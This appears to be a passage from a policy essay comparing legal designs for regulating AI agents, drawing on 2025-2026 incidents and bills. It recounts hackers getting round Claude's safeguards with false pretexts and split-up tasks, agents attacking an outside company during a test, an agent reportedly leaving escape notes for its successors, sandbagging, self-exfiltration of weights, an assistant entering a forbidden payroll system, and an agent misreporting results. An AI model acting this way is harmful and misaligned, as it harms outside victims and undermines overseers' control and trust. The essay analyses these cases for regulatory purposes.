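2. A rule based only on capability therefore covers every strong model, including those that never exceed their instructions.
3. The law should not burden well-behaved models as heavily as dangerous ones.
4. It should therefore also count what models do unasked.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. O'Keefe and colleagues write about agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and that includes many crimes. The law does not treat accountants as embezzlers just because they know enough to embezzle.

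A capability rule could require a developer to test a strong model and guard it against theft without prohibiting its sale. These requirements would apply however well the model behaves, just as a lorry driver needs a special licence however carefully he drives.

A more basic problem with the third premise is that a model can stay within its instructions and still be dangerous. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loyal agent. A law-following AI serves its user but refuses to break the law, while an "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever it expects the user to benefit. A henchman that committed crimes only on request would pass a test for spontaneous misconduct but would still be very useful to criminals. O'Keefe and colleagues expect considerable demand for henchmen, partly because many ordinary people might not mind if their agents broke the law in small ways for them.

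In O'Keefe and colleagues' second scenario, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election orders a team of military AI agents to kill the opposing candidate. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, so the harm comes from following orders. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following AI is strongest in government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits.

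Regulators would therefore need to know how a model responds to bad orders, as well as what it does without orders, to separate safe models from dangerous ones. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting should first have to demonstrate that it follows the law. They leave open which laws it should have to follow, and are unsure whether the requirement makes sense in other settings. Such a demonstration would also have the same statistical limits as a certificate that spontaneous action is rare.

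### Attacks that people order

The misuse argument is the main objection to a rule that counts only spontaneous action:

1. Anyone who can write a prompt can turn a model's capability into action.
2. Some of those people want to do harm.
3. A model that never acts unasked can therefore still run a serious attack.
4. A rule that counted only spontaneous action would not cover that attack.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, to spy on roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

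Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The hackers chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and getting inside, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. But Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

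Claude's safety training should have prevented the campaign. The hackers got around it by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security companies and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude still did what they asked, so a rule limited to spontaneous action would not have applied. The hackers' approvals might also have counted as human oversight under California's test.

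Others have since adopted the method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the work while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations with malware that AI agents rewrote whenever security products detected it. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they do not show how common such attacks are.

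Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase. Most of the account holders used Claude to write malware and other tools. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it to move through a network after breaking in, so the Chinese campaign was unusual even among the hackers Anthropic had caught.

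Evidence also comes from government. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC blamed freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency named PentAGI as one of these frameworks. Anthropic also mentions PentAGI, describing it as a public package that automates much of an attack.

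The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that basic security would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But it also found that the frameworks work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. If so, attackers will still choose the goals, and a rule about what models do unasked will not affect them.

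Researchers who test agents already separate harm that users request from other kinds. AgentHarm, an early benchmark from 2024, gave agents plainly harmful tasks to see whether they would comply. OS-Harm, a later benchmark, covers deliberate misuse, planted instructions and misbehaviour by the model itself. A rule limited to spontaneous action would cover the model's own misbehaviour but not deliberate misuse.

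| What the test gives the agent | Who asked for the harm | Covered by a rule limited to spontaneous action? |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful request from the user | The user | No |
| A harmful instruction planted in a web page or file | An outsider with no authority | Yes, because nobody with authority asked |
| An ordinary request, followed by misbehaviour | Nobody | Yes, unless the act counts as a means to the user's goal |
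| An ordinary request with a hidden hazard, as in *SEAM* | Nobody | Probably not, because the user ordered the act |

*SEAM* does not compare rates of harmful action between benchmarks, because they test different kinds of harm. For the same reason, a legislator cannot use these rates to decide whether misuse or misbehaviour is more common.

### What filters and criminal law leave uncovered

Defenders of a narrow rule can accept all this evidence and reply that other measures already deal with misuse. Hacking is a crime with or without AI, and a person who orders an attack is guilty of it. Developers can also filter harmful requests and ban the accounts that make them. On this view, the rule is needed for spontaneous action, which these measures don't cover.

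Some evidence suggests that filters work. In the cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found only one that involved misuse of its Fable or Mythos models. It was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on a model's output. Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to carry out harmful hacking tasks. But this is not a controlled comparison. Attackers may have preferred models they already knew how to use, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects. In the Chinese campaign, Anthropic detected the hackers only after they had broken into several organisations.

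Banning an account also works only if the attacker owns it. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, from several companies and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Resellers can hide who their customers are. Someone who runs an open model on their own computers has no account to ban and can remove the filters.

Criminal law needs a defendant, and hackers who work for a foreign state are unlikely to turn up in court. Krook considers an anonymous user whose intent nobody can establish, and teams of agents that hire people through online labour platforms. On one such platform, RentAHuman, an agent advertised for somebody to hand its user a cold Pepsi outside Soho House in Barcelona. That errand was innocent, but someone who collects a package for an agent may know just as little about the purpose, and Krook thinks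 the liability of such workers probably depends on what they knew. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that an AI henchman would be less likely than a human accomplice to betray its employer for a plea bargain, and that the employer might be able to erase its memory.

In all these cases somebody gave an order, but the law may be unable to find or punish that person. According to the responsibility argument, spontaneous acts need special treatment because the law has nobody to punish. If that justifies extra duties for developers, it also justifies them when foreign spies or anonymous criminals order an attack.

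The developer may be the only party the law can reach. Ayres and Balkin argue that designers are responsible for foreseeable misuse of their systems. They were writing about defamation, but hackers' misuse of coding agents has been foreseeable at least since Anthropic described it in November 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar point. We blame a stabbing on the person who held the knife, but if a knife could detect that its holder meant to kill somebody, and could fold itself shut, they think the law could reasonably require it to do so. Krook would make developers strictly liable for some kinds of public harm. He would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI's guardrails, but that would help only when the police could find the offender.

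The danger of misuse does not justify banning every model that can hack, because defenders need many of the same capabilities as attackers. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from its investigation of the Chinese campaign, and it runs a scheme that lets verified security workers do things its filters would otherwise block.

It also does not justify ignoring spontaneous action. A filter that blocked every request from criminals would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's own engineers set those agents to work.

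## Rules that combine capability, behaviour and authorised scope

OpenAI's engineers asked for a solved exercise and got a break-in at Hugging Face, while the Chinese hackers asked for break-ins and got them. A legislator who wants one law to deal with both has roughly four designs to choose from:

- A capability rule sets duties by what a model can do when evaluators instruct it.
- A spontaneous-action rule counts only what a model does when nobody told it to.
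- A tiered rule uses capability to decide which safeguards a model needs, then tightens or relaxes them on evidence of how the model tends to behave.
- A scope rule requires a report or review of any serious act outside the authorised scope, whoever began the task.

Most real proposals mix these designs, and at least one measures something else.

### What a model can do on instruction

Under a capability rule, the regulator looks at the results of instructed tests. The developer must then show either that the model fell short of the threshold or that its safeguards are good enough for a model that reached it.

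Most company safety policies require specific safeguards once a model reaches a set level of capability. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in METR's comparison of twelve policies, requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High", and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by the risk a model would pose "absent mitigation measures", so an effective filter does not lower a model's rating. As of December 2025, nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development.

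A company that sets its own threshold, runs the test and judges the result can evade the rule by testing badly. Only seven of the twelve policies commit to evaluations that try to draw out everything a model can do. A model may also underperform when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists sandbagging among the forms of misbehaviour that researchers continue to discover.

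The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would have licensed outside verification organisations assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These organisations would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, and it lets the Commerce Department raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will not be covered until Congress changes the rule.

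Examiners also need staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework built around a mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main source of expertise on advanced AI. Developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up. The institute adds that government assessors might be faster than a new private assessment industry, since there are only roughly five frontier laboratories to examine. CAISI receives about $10 million a year, according to CNAS, while UK AISI receives about $88 million.

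Regulators would also have learned little from the 2026 incidents under a capability rule. The evaluators already knew that the models could hack, but the models' targets surprised them.

### Counting only what nobody ordered

A rule on spontaneous action could be a condition of sale. The developer would then have to prove that spontaneous acts occur at a low rate, which no affordable test can do if they are very rare. The rule could instead require reports of incidents, in which case someone would have to establish after each incident that nobody had ordered the act.

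That is a hard thing for a regulator to prove, so it would be more practical to presume that an act was spontaneous unless the developer could produce the order. But a developer that wanted to avoid a report would then need only one sentence to point to, and it could arrange for that sentence to exist in advance. Suppose the accounts assistant's system prompt included this line:

> You may contact anyone, use any system you can reach and take any step you judge useful to the company.

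The email to the regulator now looks instructed, as would a search of the payroll system or an unexpected payment to a supplier, even though nobody has forged or backdated anything. The line would probably also make such acts more common, since instructions to act independently had one of the largest effects in *Propensity Inference*. The easiest way to comply with the rule would therefore increase the conduct while reducing the number of reports.

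Civil liability discourages such prompts to some extent, because a company that has authorised an agent to do anything will struggle to disown what the agent does. But the company that deploys the agent usually writes the prompt and would face the lawsuits, while the developer would normally have the duty to report and so would benefit from the exemption. A developer could even supply the authorising sentence as a default setting.

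A drafter could close the loophole by treating an instruction as an order only if it names the act or plainly implies it, so that a general licence never counts. Courts would then have to decide what each instruction implied, which means working out what the task allowed, so the drafter might as well have written a scope rule.

No major bill in Congress is a pure example of this design. The closest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July. It covers four kinds of incident:

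- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Companies earning at least $500 million a year from such a system would have to be able to shut it down, and would have 15 days to report an incident. If they disobeyed an emergency order, they could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

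Intention is a different test from instruction. Read literally, the bill would cover a sufficiently damaging attack ordered by a criminal, because no reputable developer intends such an attack. A rule based only on spontaneous action would not cover it. But the bill would have a similar loophole, because a developer that described its system's intended goal as "helping users succeed" could argue that almost anything the system did was in pursuit of that goal.

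A more immediate problem is that the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* says that a repeat of the Hugging Face breach would not appear to trigger the emergency powers. The same goes for the incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI. A regulator might argue that a test is no longer red-teaming once its agents reach the internet, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, but the bill has no such requirement for "other structured testing".

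### Capability tiers adjusted by behaviour

Any rule based only on hacking ability would presumably put Claude Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in its top tier, although Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders far more often in UK AISI's October scenarios. Under a tiered rule that also considered behaviour, a regulator could require human approval for anything Mythos 5 did beyond a list of named targets, while letting Mythos 5.1 work under live monitoring. Both would still need strong security and filters for harmful requests, because criminals could steal or misuse even a well-behaved model.

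The European Commission's code of practice lets developers combine capability and behaviour in their risk tiers but does not require it. In a measure that METR quotes, developers must define the tiers in terms of capabilities and "may additionally incorporate model propensities". The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Many developers will probably leave propensities out while methods for measuring them are so new.

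The regulator would have to measure both capability and behaviour, and bad behaviour is much easier to prove than good. A sensible rule would therefore start every model in a tier on strict safeguards, tighten them after a few bad results, and relax them only slowly, requiring the developer to prove that each relaxation is justified. The regulator's measure of behaviour should include how readily a model obeys criminals.

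Developers could also use prompts to game this rule. A company could escape a spontaneous-action rule by deploying a broad prompt, whereas it could score well on a propensity test by submitting the model with a narrow prompt, full of instructions to consult humans, and letting customers replace it later. Evaluators should therefore test the model under the broadest prompt that the developer lets its customers write.

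A developer could also choose a favourable set of scenarios. Mythos 5.1, for example, would get a much better rating with UK AISI's scenarios than with Anthropic's. If the regulator wrote the scenarios and kept them secret, developers could not choose them or train on them, but somebody would have to pay for replacements whenever they leaked.

### Certificates based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a certificate that resembles a tiered rule, but its five levels are based on how much an agent involves its user. The certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, such as UK AISI or METR, along with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The body would then run private tests.

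In these tests, which the essay calls assisted evaluations, a user stands by to help. The agent first attempts its tasks alone. If it reaches the required success rate, it is at level five, where the user only observes. If it fails, the user gives approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The least help it needs to succeed determines its level. This could take five rounds, so evaluators may start at the level they expect.

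Some parts of a combined rule are much easier to prove than a low rate of spontaneous action. If the software cannot send an email until somebody clicks "approve", an inspector can confirm that by reading the code and trying it. The drawback is frequent paperwork, because a new tool or environment invalidates the certificate, though minor changes could go through a faster review.

The certificate does not measure whether an agent does things nobody asked for, or what it does for malicious users. The Chinese hackers approved the important steps of their campaign, so their agent might have ranked below the top level. The essay concludes that an agent that earns money alone and one that needs a simple approval to do so pose similar risks. It also warns about users who approve everything without reading it.

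The definition of "user" includes other AI systems, so a company could exploit it by making a second agent the approver. The first agent could then qualify for a lower level without involving a human. A regulator that adopted the scheme should count only approvals from people.

Interface also has five levels of autonomy, but it uses them to decide who is liable when something goes wrong. Liability stays largely with the user at the lower levels and moves towards the developer as the user loses control. This follows British law on self-driving cars, under which the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. Shifting liability in this way gives developers a reason to keep users nominally in charge, for example by adding approval requests that few people will read.

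### Reporting acts outside the authorised scope

Under a scope rule, the developer must report any serious action an agent takes without permission from somebody with authority. The regulator does not have to measure how often this happens, establish a motive or prove that no order existed. The rule does not require the developer to stop selling the model, but the developer must keep good records, notice when an agent exceeds its permission and explain what happened.

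Arnold and Llerena come closest to this design. They argue that deception and loss of control should be sufficient to trigger a report but not necessary. Under their proposal, clear deception would be enough without the other elements that California requires. An incident with no deception could still qualify if it revealed information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that demonstrates a failure of safety or security.

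These grounds are wider than a pure scope rule, since an unexpected result in an authorised test might count. They also treat instructions differently from New York's old clause. Under them, a report should state, among other things, what prompts and incentives the developer gave the model. The regulator therefore learns from the report whether anybody asked for the act, and the developer does not have to settle that question before deciding whether to file.

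The existing terms are hard to apply. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads the FRONTIER Act's "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox, though Arnold and Llerena doubt that the term fits such a case. A rule based on whether an agent had entered a system its operator had no right to enter would avoid this dispute.

The main objection to a wide trigger is that it would produce too many reports. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and go outside their scope in one task out of 10,000. That is 100 acts a day, or about 36,500 a year, and most would be trivial. If one in a hundred is serious, there is still one serious act a day. A rule limited to serious acts would therefore depend heavily on its definition of "serious", which might cover acts that enter somebody else's system, deceive a person, disable a safeguard or cannot easily be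 undone.

Arnold and Llerena would keep costs down by letting developers report many events periodically and anonymise or combine them. In an emergency, a company could send a short notice first and the details later. They also warn that companies will skip risk assessments or do them badly if they only have to report what the assessments find, so the law should set minimum requirements for these assessments.

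Developers can also game a scope rule by not monitoring their agents, so the rule needs to come with a duty to monitor. According to CNAS, OpenAI seems not to have known that its agents had reached Hugging Face until about a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the attack. CNAS also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent left notes in the company's systems, apparently with instructions for future versions on how to escape its constraints. That incident harmed nobody outside the company, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that companies are under less pressure to disclose such incidents.

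Companies can evidently make these reports, since LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told European regulators about the July breach. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration's framework for frontier AI still had no public standard for reporting incidents.

### A bill that mixes the triggers

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require reports to the Commerce Department within seven days. Some of its triggers are capabilities, such as a model's ability to speed up attacks on critical infrastructure. Others are acts, including attempts, successful or not, to deceive operators, resist shutdown or get unauthorised access to a system.

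The bill excludes behaviour that appears solely because an evaluation was designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would behave in deployment. This exception is much narrower than the Kill Switch bill's. The Hugging Face breach would probably be reportable, since OpenAI did not design its exercise to elicit an attack on a real company.

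It also covers near misses, where only luck or an outsider prevented a serious risk to the public or national security. UK AISI's incident is a good candidate because a volunteer maintainer refused the malicious code, but the developer could dispute how serious the risk was.

One oddly drafted trigger would require a developer to report a model that, "when unprompted", shows it can greatly accelerate or automate AI research. Engineers assign nearly all the AI research that models do. Read literally, the trigger would not apply to a laboratory that ordered its models to automate the whole process, although it would apply if a model tried to do so without being asked.

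To encourage candour, the bill would stop courts from admitting a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and stop governments from using it to regulate or punish the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. Agencies could still use the report to deal with a danger. Anyone whose systems an AI agent had damaged could still sue, but would need other evidence.

### Five cases under four rules

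Each design can look reasonable until someone applies it to the cases the other designs were written for. In the table, "applies in advance" means the developer has duties before anything happens.

| Case | Capability rule | Spontaneous-action rule | Tiered rule | Scope rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordered cyberattack:** a criminal tells an agent to break into a hospital's network | Applies in advance if tests show the model can do it | Does not apply | Applies in advance, more strictly if the model readily obeys such orders | Applies only if the criminal's permission is not enough |
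| **Ordered goal, harmful means:** an agent told to solve a hacking exercise attacks an outside company | Applies in advance if tests show the model can do it | Applies unless an order for the goal covers the means | Applies in advance, more strictly if tests reveal such attacks | Applies |
| **Report under a licence:** the accounts assistant, told to act without waiting for approval, emails evidence of fraud to the regulator | Does not apply, because sending an email takes no dangerous capability | Applies unless a general licence counts as an order | May justify an approval step for outside email if the model is already in a regulated tier | Applies only if the licence did not extend to outsiders and the disclosure was serious |
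| **Unasked, unrelated act:** an agent reviewing security alerts copies its own weights to an outside server | Applies in advance if tests show the model can do it | Applies | Applies in advance, more strictly if tests reveal such copying | Applies |
| **Forbidden act:** the accounts assistant gets into a payroll system that its prompt puts off limits | Applies only if the model passes a hacking threshold | Applies | May justify tighter access controls if the model is already in a regulated tier | Applies if the intrusion was serious |

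The scope rule misses the ordered attack if the authorised scope is whatever the person assigning the task has permitted. The criminal has permitted the attack, so there is nothing to report. The rule needs to add that nobody can authorise an agent to do what they have no right to do themselves. The hospital never gave permission, so the attack is outside any scope the criminal could set. This limit also stops a broad system prompt from excusing harm to outsiders. A company can let its assistant use "any system you can reach", but it can only authorise access to its own systems. The prompt would still excuse damage inside the company.

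Under the spontaneous-action rule, whether the attack during the hacking exercise counts as spontaneous depends on how the drafter defined an order. Under the scope rule, the attack was out of scope however an order is defined, because the engineers never had the right to let their agents into another company's network. A capability rule would have required safeguards beforehand, but evaluators usually switch some of them off for this kind of test, so the rule would have helped only if it also covered how developers contain their tests.

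Many people would want the assistant to send the fraud report. If a law penalised the developer each time an assistant sent one, developers would train their agents not to report fraud. Requiring developers to report these cases to a regulator carries less of that risk, especially if they can do so in a periodic summary, and would let the regulator see whether the assistant was usually right.

The payroll intrusion may do no harm, since the assistant looked up a missing payment and finished the accounts. But the assistant ignored a clear instruction, so the intrusion is better evidence about the model than many acts that do more damage. A scope rule that applies only to very serious acts would miss this evidence. A capability rule would also miss it, because getting into payroll might require only a colleague's password. Periodically counting forbidden acts, including minor ones, would capture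 it with little effort.

Some of the disagreement in the table is only about timing. Capability and tiered rules impose duties before an incident, while a scope rule mostly takes effect after one, so a legislature could adopt both a tiered rule and a scope rule without contradiction.

### Amodei's outline for federal legislation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a package of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He set out five principles, none of which depends on whether anybody asked a model to act: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry.

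The outline described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) is mainly a capability rule. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks, and the government could block training, internal use or release. Tests for loss of control would presumably have to examine behaviour as well as ability, which would move the outline towards a tiered rule. Companies would also have to disclose "serious incidents", and this requirement could work like a scope rule, depending on how Congress defined the term.

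Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait a set period before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. A spontaneous-action test would not have helped Amodei, because engineers would ordinarily order that work and a rule limited to unprompted research would exempt nearly all of it. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. A legal speed limit would impose similar delays on every frontier company, including those that disagreed about the danger.

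The government's power to block models would depend on the threshold Congress set. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that asked governments to require testing, external evaluators and continuing disclosure of incidents. Quartz (2026) reported that it would cover models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, if their developers earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. A confidential draft bill based on the framework later leaked. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it might cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and only if a federal judge agreed. TechSpot remarked that harm just below these thresholds would apparently be acceptable. None of the 2026 incidents in the earlier table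 caused damage close to that scale, although a regulator could argue that they revealed a model capable of it.

Amodei's November wording is looser. It refers to "an unacceptable risk to the public" and a defined administrative process for deciding what that means. Regulators would have more discretion to act on evidence such as Mythos 5's record, but developers would be less certain about what they had to prove.

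The outline may not become law soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with the Democrats.
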